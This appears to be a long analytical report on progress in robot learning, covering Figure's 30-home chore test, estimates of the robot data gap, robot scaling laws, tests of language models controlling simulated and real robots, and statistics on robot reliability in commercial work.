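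The team searched the training data for similar examples and found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket, along with some from a public dataset made with a different robot arm. The task as a whole was new, but the training data included parts of it, and a search of such a large dataset could easily have missed other examples. In its announcement, the company doesn't report the number of attempts for the air fryer or the shirts, and it claims only early signs that the model can recombine its skills. These results show that robots can sometimes do a job nobody demonstrated, but how often they can do it is still unclear.

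### Thirty rented homes

Figure has run the largest of these tests in new homes. It published *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization* on September 17, 2026. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for its humanoids to work in "without any new training".

The robots had trained on all three test chores, but in other places. Figure recorded nothing in the 30 homes beforehand and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the chore training data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), in Spanish, gives the scoring rules. The robot had to finish the entire chore, and an attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety. A folded towel's corners had to meet within about an inch, and the robot had at most three minutes per towel.

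Figure compared two sets of policies with the same design and chore training. It trained one set from scratch and pretrained the other on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday work. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, repeats the counts from Figure's chart.

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
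| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Put two pillows and both duvet corners in place and smooth the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the total without Index, but the counts work out at 8.3%.)

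With 420 attempts, chance could shift a score of 56% by about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more because the robot made several attempts in each home. The difference between the two sets is far too large to be luck. The strict scoring also makes the robots look worse than they would to someone watching. If the robot's attempts at 14 toys were independent, a robot that cleared the whole room 40% of the time would get about 94% of the toys into the basket. To clear the room 95% of the time, it would need to get 99.6% of them in.

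The jump from 8% to 56% overstates Index's benefit in one respect, because it compares Index with no pretraining at all. Developers rarely train a robot from scratch, and Figure's own earlier model, Helix 02, started from a model that had already learned from images and text. A more useful comparison is between Helix 2.5 and a Helix 02 policy that had trained in the test location. According to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (in Chinese), the two had about the same success rate, but Helix 2.5 used half as much data for the chore.

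These results cover new places and new objects together, but not new tasks, and Figure needed a separate policy for each chore. Wallstreetcn also reports that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index, which Figure offers as evidence that the robots learned something general. But users were uploading about 43,000 hours of video a day to Index when Figure launched it publicly, and 1.90% of that would be around 800 hours of a single chore every day. Figure says it hasn't solved general-purpose humanoids.

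### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given the best-known estimate of how much data robots might need and how long it would take to collect. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough check on text alone gives a similar number. One of Meta's language models was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, and it took many people most of a year to make. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

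Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long. The number is based on the assumptions that nobody speeds up data collection and that robots need as much data as language models do. The second assumption already looks too pessimistic, since π0.5 learned to clean unfamiliar kitchens from 400 hours of data collected in homes, plus data from other sources. The gap is still useful for comparing plans to get more data.

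Simulation could in principle supply any amount of training data, but Goldberg shares Hausman's doubts about using it for manipulation. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Like Hausman, Goldberg favors data from robots that already do commercial work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes package-sorting machines that collected 22 years of data over four years, from more than 100 million packages. He thinks companies should use conventional engineering to get robots good enough to sell, then improve them with the data they record at work, as Waymo does with its taxis. A fleet of 200,000 robots working 12 hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in a year. Most of those robots would do only one job each, a weakness that Hausman's plan shares. Goldberg proposes moving gradually from each job to a similar one.

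Another approach is to record people using tools shaped like a robot's hand. The company Generalist trained its first large model on 270,000 hours of such recordings, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, and had half a million hours, or 57 years, by the time of its next one. Counting these recordings, the gap has already shrunk from 100,000-fold to less than 2,000-fold. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* explains that people wear a pair of pincers that record small movements and images as they work. Generalist says each of its headline results required only about an hour of additional data from an actual robot.

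### What Index could add

Goldberg was doubtful about video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but recovering exact finger movements from flat images is extremely hard. Figure's response is to pay people to film their own work from a first-person view. Figure's *Introducing Index* puts the upload rate at 30 minutes of video every second, which comes to 4.9 years a day:

100,000 years ÷ 4.9 years a day ≈ 20,400 days ≈ 56 years

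By September the rate had risen to about 35 minutes a second, according to Wallstreetcn. At that rate, the time would fall to 48 years. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times as much, and at 100 times the original rate the time would be about seven months.

That last number is hard to believe. Index had about 44,000 weekly users at launch, so the original rate works out to roughly an hour a day per user. At that pace, a hundred times as much would take more than four million people. Even at a dollar an hour, Figure would pay them about $1.6 billion a year, but it has committed just over $1 billion to data and computing combined for the next 12 months. The uploads also include clips that Figure later discards because they are poor, fraudulent or too similar to others.

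### Why an hour of video is not an hour of robot data

A robot's recording includes the exact position of every joint and the command that moved it. Video of a person includes neither, so software has to estimate how the hand moved, and its estimates contain errors. Video also leaves out force, which is Brooks's main complaint. Kareer and colleagues could not reliably tell from video how far a person's hand was open, so their model had to learn from robot data alone when to open and close its gripper.

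How useful human video is depends on the task. In the egg and dresser tests, it was nearly as useful as the same amount of data from the robot itself, but for clearing a table the robot data was much better. Human video may be enough for walking around a home. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone. Walking involves no grasping, and a camera captures most of what the robot needs to know.

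The amount of other data matters too. In the *UniWAM* experiments, human video hurt performance below 1,000 hours and improved it above that, so an hour of video can't be worth a fixed amount of robot data. If it were worth six minutes of robot data, Index would take about 560 years instead of 56 to close Goldberg's gap at its original rate.

However, a little robot data can make the video much more useful. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at NVIDIA on 20,854 hours of human video, then on about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar jobs at matching tables. They tested it on five fiddly jobs, including unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe, using a robot hand with 22 joints. The robot saw 20 to 100 demonstrations of each job, so the results show generalization to a new body, from human hands to a robot hand, rather than to new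 jobs. Pretraining on human video raised average task completion by more than 55% over training from scratch, with at least 20 attempts per job. It also raised the success rate of a different robot, with three-fingered hands, by over 30 percentage points.

### How little computing robot models use

Language models improved partly because companies spent far more on computing. Companies have not done the same for robot models. The research group Epoch AI found that, as of August 2025, the largest robot manipulation models used about 1% as much computing for training as the largest AI models of any kind.

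Even that comparison favors the robot models, because Epoch AI counted the computing used to train any language or image model inside them. Among ten models it examined more closely, the most computing used specifically for robot training was about 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest model in the comparison, took 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as much.

Several labs that make the best manipulation models also train far larger models for other purposes, so they could have used more computing if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI concludes that these labs mainly lack data, and are perhaps also held back by hardware. If so, robots could improve quickly once the data exists, because the computing is already available. The 1% figure may also be out of date, since Wallstreetcn reports that the company Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training Helix.

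### Scaling laws for robots

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters or the amount of data or computing used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to the results of small training runs and use it to predict the result of a larger one. Such laws gave companies the confidence to spend heavily on language models, and several teams have now published them for robots.

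Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, and measured how badly each predicted hand movements in videos it had not seen. The results fit this formula almost perfectly:

error = a − b × ln(hours)

Here a and b are constants, so each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, about 0.69 × b. The average share of each task that robots completed also rose with each increase in data, starting at 30% with 1,000 hours. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because with enough data it would give an error below zero.

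Figure has a similar law for Index. It trained four models on increasing amounts of the data, up to eight times the smallest, then gave each the same training on robot data and measured how well it predicted a robot's next movement. Before the largest run, Figure predicted its error from the smaller ones and missed by only 0.54% of the total improvement. That is impressive, but the runs cover only three doublings of the data, and a hundredfold increase would be almost seven.

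*Mind to Hand* (2025) gives a scaling law for teams that run out of new data and train on the same recordings repeatedly. Each repetition is worth less than the one before, by a fraction of about 1 − e^(−1/R), where R is a constant the team has to measure. If R were 10, each repetition would be worth about 10% less than the last.

### From prediction error to finished chores

Most of these laws forecast how accurately a model predicts the next movement. Even when almost every prediction is accurate, one bad grasp can leave the towels unfolded. Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error and real performance were closely correlated, but they tested jobs for which the robot had demonstrations. Figure and Generalist also measured prediction error after training for particular jobs. We therefore can't tell from these laws how much data a robot would need before it could do a job that nobody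 had shown it.

Laws for the failure rate itself are more directly useful, and less encouraging. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that on three simple tasks, such as putting a peg in a hole, failures fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, N:

failure rate = k × N^(−β)

where k and β are constants for the task. Suppose ten times as much data halved the failure rate. A robot that failed half the time would fail 25% of the time after a tenfold increase and 12.5% after a hundredfold one, but getting down to 1% would take about 440,000 times as much data. A larger β makes this far easier, so a company would want to measure β before promising anyone a date.

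The amount of data a robot needs, N, also depends on how precise the task is. For a given success rate, the authors find that the logarithm of N is linear in 1 ÷ (P − c), where P measures the precision the task demands and c is a constant of the robot system. As P approaches c, N grows without limit. If this relationship holds, no amount of data will get a robot past c, and the maker would have to change the system, for instance with better sensors or a steadier arm.

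Real robots may also stop improving sooner than a power law predicts. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that a robot folded clothes successfully 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% after 120 hours. A power law through those two points predicts 88% at 160 hours, but the actual rate was 82%, though the difference could be chance. The paper attributes the plateau to a common weakness of imitation, that expert demonstrations don't cover the robot's own mistakes. Here too, people had to step in and correct the robot. The test varied the clothes and the robot's starting position only slightly, so progress slowed even without the added difficulty of a new home.

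A scaling law also assumes that developers keep training robots in roughly the same way. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that robots may improve faster than scaling laws predict, because the most capable general AI models might learn to control robots themselves or find much better ways to train them.

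## Do better software agents make better robots?

If FAI is right that general AI models might learn to control robots, or find better ways to train them, then forecasts based on robot data alone will predict capable robots too late. Software agents are improving very quickly, and some of that progress would carry over to robots. Researchers have tried both routes. Language models are still bad at controlling a robot's joints directly, but they do much better when they can write programs or use a control policy that already works.

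### Four ways to connect a language model to a robot

Suppose a language model has to make a robot arm put a plate on a stove. It could command the arm directly, choosing one small movement after each camera image until the plate is in place. It could write a controller, an ordinary program that turns sensor readings into movements without further help from the model. It could train a policy by setting up a simulated kitchen and writing a formula that rewards progress toward the stove. Or it could supervise a policy someone else trained, giving it instructions and overruling it when its next movement looks wrong.

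Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic tested all four methods in *Claude plays robotics* (2026), using twelve general language models from five companies. The robots were mostly simulated and included an arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The newest models date from spring 2026, so today's would probably score higher.

### Direct control

Each model used the arm to attempt 40 kitchen tasks, five times each. At every step, the model received images and the gripper's force readings, then returned seven numbers that set how the hand should move and turn and whether the gripper should close. Several models never completed a task. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%).

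Newer models did get further before failing, and were more likely to reach the right object and grasp it. Extra time for reasoning made little difference to most of them. It helped to let the model place a small red X anywhere in the gripper camera's image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The model apparently struggled in large part because it didn't know exactly where things were. On a real arm, a depth camera could supply some of that information.

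Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. The results don't refute him, because these models can't do every remote job. But models that write professional software failed at least 94% of the time at tasks like moving a plate, which shows that a model can be much better at computer work than at controlling a robot arm.

The humanoid was harder still, because it has 29 joints and can fall over. Newer models got better at keeping it balanced once it was upright. But no model got the robot to stand up from the floor, whether by commanding it directly, writing a controller or training a policy.

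### Why the simulator had to wait

Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the language models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A humanoid that started to tip would probably fall before the first correction arrived. With extended reasoning, the delay was much longer, typically 15 to 60 seconds for two of the Claude models.

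Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model worked out each command for a legged robot. Otherwise nearly every test would have failed because the robot fell over while waiting. The scores for direct control of the legged robots are thus an upper limit, showing how well the models would do if they were fast enough. The humanoid stayed on the floor even with unlimited time between commands, so speed can't be the only problem. The team did not pause the simulator for the arm, because it doesn't fall over while it waits, so its 5.5% score already includes the effect of the models' delays.

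Closing a gap of 200 to 400 times would take about eight doublings in speed. Robot makers can avoid that wait by giving the fast work to a small network, as Figure does with Helix. But even Helix's slow network updates seven to nine times a second, roughly 20 to 40 times as often as the language models in these tests.

### Writing controllers and training policies

A controller avoids the delay because the model writes it in advance and the robot's computer then runs it at full speed. The best models wrote controllers that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. But in tests where the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

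On simpler problems, such as balancing a pendulum, most newer models were hardly better than older ones on the first attempt. They pulled ahead on later attempts by revising programs that had failed. Software agents usually work this way, and it suits a simulator, where a failed attempt does no harm. The skill is less useful on a real robot, where failures are slow and expensive.

On the simple problems, nearly all the models got worse results by training a policy than by writing a program. Training is easier to get wrong because the model has to choose the reward, the network and the training schedule together, and only a long run shows whether they suit each other. The exception was a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it before. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a good policy for it.

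I would not read much into the failure to train a humanoid to stand, because the models had far fewer resources than a robot company has. They had four hours, at most 200,000 parameters for the policy, and up to 32 simulated environments by default. Figure's balance network has 50 times as many parameters and trained in thousands of times as many environments.

### Supervising a policy that already works

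For the supervision tests, the team paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposes each movement of the arm. The language model could accept, adjust or replace the movement. Every language model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm directly.

However, every model supervising MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone on the 40 familiar tasks. Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled MolmoAct too often. The supervisors mostly interfered with movements that were already good. To test whether they could correct bad ones, the team made three new tasks that MolmoAct had never completed. Some of the supervised systems beat MolmoAct on these, though only Mythos Preview completed a significant portion of its attempts. The result is encouraging, but each model made only 36 attempts.

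A home robot would face both situations every day, so a supervisor would be most valuable if it could tell them apart. Older models were about as likely to accept MolmoAct's wrong proposals as its right ones. The newer Claude models deferred less when the policy was failing, even when they couldn't correct the mistake.

The four-legged robot came with a ready-made walking policy, so the language model only had to set its speed and direction. On eleven tests of navigation and memory, the best average score was 54 out of 100. The models lost track of where the robot was, and telling them which way it faced helped in every configuration. On a real robot, no model could complete one loop of the office hallways. In another run, Opus 4.6 recognized a small trash can, judged it to be out of the way, and steered the robot into it. The robot caught its leg and dragged the can a couple of meters.

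Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that plans for Google's robots, supervises in much the same way. It follows a job on live video, as The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model can locate a given moment in a video to within 0.96 seconds on average. A glass pushed off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A supervisor with that precision can notice the broken glass and change the plan, but the policy would have to catch the glass.

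### Project Fetch

Anthropic has also compared a language model with people. In August 2025, two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the programming tasks alone, three times each. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

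The model had to connect to the robot's camera and to its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also had to write a program for driving the robot by hand, track the robot's path and detect the ball. Finally, it had to combine these steps so that the robot fetched the ball by itself.

| | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five tasks before the fetching | Lines of code |
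|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

Claude was about 38 times as fast as the team without it on the four shared tasks. It would compare less well with professional roboticists, and two teams are a small sample. But the improvement over time is hard to dismiss. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone got stuck on the first step, connecting to the robot. Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics between the two attempts.

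The next task was to bring the ball back to the starting point. Claude's program could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it in the right direction, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. The employees' programs had also failed. People who drove the robot by hand could do it after some practice, because they saw the ball drifting and adjusted the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience eventually wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

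Most of what Claude did quickly was software work, such as finding the right way to read a sensor. It failed at the part that depended on contact with a moving object, which also makes manipulation difficult. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably manage the fetching with more time and better supporting software.

### The agent at the top of RoboLab

The best result for language models comes from RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated manipulation tasks that NVIDIA uses to rank robot control systems. AMP1, which NVIDIA classifies as a language-model agent, leads by a wide margin. Some of the standings on December 5, 2026 are shown below.

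| System | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | World model | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | World-action model | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero | World-action model | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 0.0% |

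Complex tasks have more steps and need more reasoning. AMP1 does almost as well on them as on simple tasks, whereas π0.5 succeeds less than half as often. We would expect this difference if the language model mainly contributed planning. But AMP1 also leads on the simple tasks, with 86.8%, so it must be better at moving objects too. Its gripper moves faster on average than any other system's, so it doesn't succeed by being slow.

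Language models fail at least 94% of the time in Anthropic's kitchen but only 14% of the time here. The tests differ, but tools probably explain a large part of the gap. AMP1 receives depth measurements as well as images, which most of the dedicated robot models do not. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because two systems that combine it with conventional motion planning score only 42.3% and 34.4%. The leaderboard doesn't list AMP1's size or memory requirements, so it is hard to judge whether a robot could carry the system on board.

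NVIDIA reports that systems rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, a test with real robots, but their success rates could still differ. Simulated depth readings can be exact, while real depth cameras have trouble with glass and shiny metal, so a system that relies on depth readings could lose much of its lead in a real kitchen. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process, so the table may already be missing stronger systems of either kind.

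Despite these doubts, RoboLab weakens the assumption that robots can improve only as fast as developers collect robot data. If developers can swap a better language model into such a system, the robot could improve without any more teleoperation.

### Speeding up the research instead

Software agents can also help improve robots without controlling them. A robotics team writes code, builds simulations, monitors training runs and looks for the causes of failures, and AI companies already use agents for several of these jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures are for AI research in general, and nobody has published comparable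 ones for robotics.

Google has given the clearest account of an agent helping to build a robot model. On November 10, 2026, it introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which sorted car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Google used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to speed up the robot model's development.

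Real cameras first filmed a scene. Argon turned the recording into a detailed simulation and generated thousands of practice attempts in it. The researchers combined these attempts with demonstrations on real robots. When a robot failed at a task, Argon reviewed the video and helped them find out why. They could then test a fix in the simulation and on physical robots.

This answers part of Hausman's objection to simulation, that somebody would have to model every object a robot might touch. If Argon can do the modeling, the labor no longer matters much, but the models still have to be accurate. A camera doesn't record how slippery or heavy an object is, and Springenberg's badly perforated cardboard might have looked normal on film until two sheets stuck together.

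Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) says the robots can now learn more than 200 new tasks in weeks instead of months. That improvement isn't all due to Argon, since Google also trained the robots on 5,000 hours of manipulation data that included touch. The finished system runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to every command, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

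How much agents can speed up robotics depends on how much of the work is physical. If p is the share of a project's time that goes to physical tests, and AI makes everything else s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ s)

Suppose physical tests take 40% of a robotics project's time and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. The project then runs 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) = 2.2 times as fast, and even infinitely fast software would raise this only to 2.5. But if good simulations also let the team skip three-quarters of its physical tests, the project runs 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.06) = 6.3 times as fast. So Argon's simulated practice could matter more than its skill at writing code.

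Judgment is another limit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. According to the article, reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Success is very slow to confirm for some robot hardware, such as a hand that must survive a year of washing dishes.

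Berman and colleagues also suggest letting language models control simulated arms and keeping the successful attempts as training data for robots. At present this would be slow. A full set of 200 attempts took 6 to 12 hours, and the best model succeeded 11 times, so it would produce one or two good examples an hour. A person operating an arm remotely could surely collect examples faster, but a company can more easily run a thousand copies of a simulator than hire a thousand operators.

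### Is robot progress as fast as software progress?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress in software agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR times people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

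chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and k equal to 1, an agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

On METR's original tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year, according to Newsroom America. METR added GPT-5 in August 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

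In 2025, METR compared time horizons across domains and found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar trends are some reason to expect fast progress in robots too, but we can't infer the rate or the starting point from them. METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and a family kitchen is messier than a programming test.

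No comparable measure exists for real robots that handle objects. Nobody has timed people on a broad set of physical tasks and then tested each new robot model on the same tasks. The closest substitutes are scores on simulated tests.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined robot score, from 0 to 1 | 0.115 (Claude Opus 4, released May 2025) | 0.389 (Claude Mythos Preview, released April 2026) |
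| RoboLab, best VLA | 5.0% (π0, released October 2024) | 49.2% (BiMind v0.5, on the board in December 2026) |

Both robot measures rose a lot, but the numbers can't show whether they rose more slowly than the software one. A time horizon can keep doubling, whereas a success rate stops at 100%, so the best VLA's success rate on RoboLab can't rise tenfold again. RoboLab also doesn't report how long a person would take to do each task, which is needed to convert its scores into a time horizon.

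A time horizon might not suit physical work. In programming, longer tasks tend to be harder because each fix exposes new problems. In housework, many long jobs are short ones repeated, and METR wouldn't count folding a hundred towels as one long task. Physical Intelligence's robot made espresso for 13 hours, but that doesn't give it a 13-hour horizon. Some of the hardest tasks for a robot hand, such as finding the right key on a bunch and turning it around in the palm, take a person only a few seconds.

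## How dependable are robots at real work?

Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of Holson's challenges but succeeded in only 52% of their attempts. A robot could meet a challenge by doing the chore once on video, but anyone who buys a robot will want it to do the chore every day.

### What a single success shows

An unreliable robot can still produce an impressive video. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89), and its maker can publish that attempt. Even an honest test leaves a lot of room for luck if it is short. When a robot succeeds n times in a row, the lowest success rate that fits the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

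lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, a single success shows only that a robot's success rate is at least 5%. Ten successes in a row raise that minimum to 74%, and twenty raise it to 86%. To show a rate of at least 99.9%, a robot would need about 3,000 successes in a row, which would take 50 hours at one item a minute.

Robotics papers rarely run enough trials to measure reliability precisely. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, reviewed 13 recent papers and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and that none gave a margin of error. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Measuring a rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 attempts. Tests are short partly because they are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points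 out that testers have to pay for robot hardware and for resetting the scene, which tests of language models don't require.

### Failures in a shift

Success rates that sound similar can mean very different numbers of failures. Suppose a robot handles 60 items an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour shift.

| Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 48 a shift |
| 96% | About 19 a shift |
| 99% | About 5 a shift |
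| 99.9% | About one every two shifts |
| 99.99% | About one every 21 shifts |

Raising a robot's success rate from 96% to 99.9% cuts failures 40-fold. How much each failure matters depends on what happens next. Rivière and Denain say that Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, calls for help when it can't handle an item. Such a failure takes a little of somebody's time, but a robot that jams a production line could stop everyone's work.

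### Errors over twenty steps

Errors compound over long jobs such as Figure's 61-action dishwasher run. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time will finish a job of 20 independent steps only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

This arithmetic helps explain the 12% success rate on household tasks in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report contrasts it with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The household tasks were also simulated, although the report calls them "real". Ticong traces the 12% figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of long chores in furnished homes, where robots completed 12.4% of tasks in full. BEHAVIOR also publishes a separate score that gives credit for partly finished tasks.

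RLBench's tasks are much shorter. A robot that got each step right 89.4% of the time would finish a 20-step job 11% of the time, so job length could account for most of the gap. Neither result measures how robots do in real homes. Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its chores in homes it had never entered, though it had trained on those chores elsewhere.

A robot can beat p²⁰ if it notices its mistakes and fixes them. Suppose it repairs a share r of its failed steps. Then

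chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))²⁰

| Steps right the first time | Repairs no mistakes | Repairs half | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 96% | 44% | 67% | 92% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

A robot that gets 96% of steps right and fixes 90% of its mistakes finishes a task more often than one that gets 99% of steps right and fixes none of its mistakes.

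Before a robot can correct a mistake, it has to notice it. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that Google's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is right 82.4% of the time when judging from video whether an attempt succeeded. The model is worse at judging how far along a job is. Google reports 57.4% accuracy on a test of this with five possible answers. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. Rivière and Denain give the example of cooking, where timing matters and burned food can't be restored.

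### Fourteen tasks, five grades

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape, then considered its success rate, speed and cost, and whether it could handle new objects and places.

| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Proven value in commercial use | Picking and placing varied goods; underwater inspection |
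| Pilot deployment | Real use in a few places or for limited purposes | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
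| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades, but only one of the 11 manipulation tasks is. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation is more forgiving. A robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A navigating robot also doesn't have to control how hard it presses on anything, and what it learns in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably. If it gets confused, it can often just stop, although delivery robots sometimes stop in the middle of the road.

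Stanford HAI reports that Waymo's driverless cars reached about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, with people off-site who could take over if necessary. The Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides that year. Batteries are a bigger problem for smaller machines. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, far short of a full shift.

The one manipulation task in the top grade reached it because a warehouse can be designed around its robots. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads heavy boxes from containers, seems to work faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the container first. Vulcan works in an area people can't enter.

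Laundry robots are also most reliable when the items are all alike. A Dyna Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and without human intervention. In a commercial laundry, Dyna's robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Physical Intelligence's robots, which folded more varied clothes, succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans.

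### What has changed since February

The grade for sorting packages looks too low. Rivière and Denain based it on an hour-long video of a Figure humanoid that was about 95% accurate and four times slower than an average worker. But Ambi Robotics' purpose-built machines have sorted more than 100 million packages for paying customers. These machines may not do everything in the task's definition, such as spreading out a plastic bag so a scanner can read its barcode, but package sorting as a whole is well beyond the laboratory stage.

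The grades for household tasks still hold. Figure's test in 30 homes is much stronger evidence that robots can tidy and fold in unfamiliar places, but it was a test, not a service that people use. Taking out the trash is now closer to a higher grade. In February, no robot had shown that it could close the bag, and in July Google's robot closed it in 44% of attempts.

That result comes from Gemini Robotics 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as Google's first model to control an entire humanoid, including its legs. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the success rates from Google's charts. The same trained model controlled all three setups.

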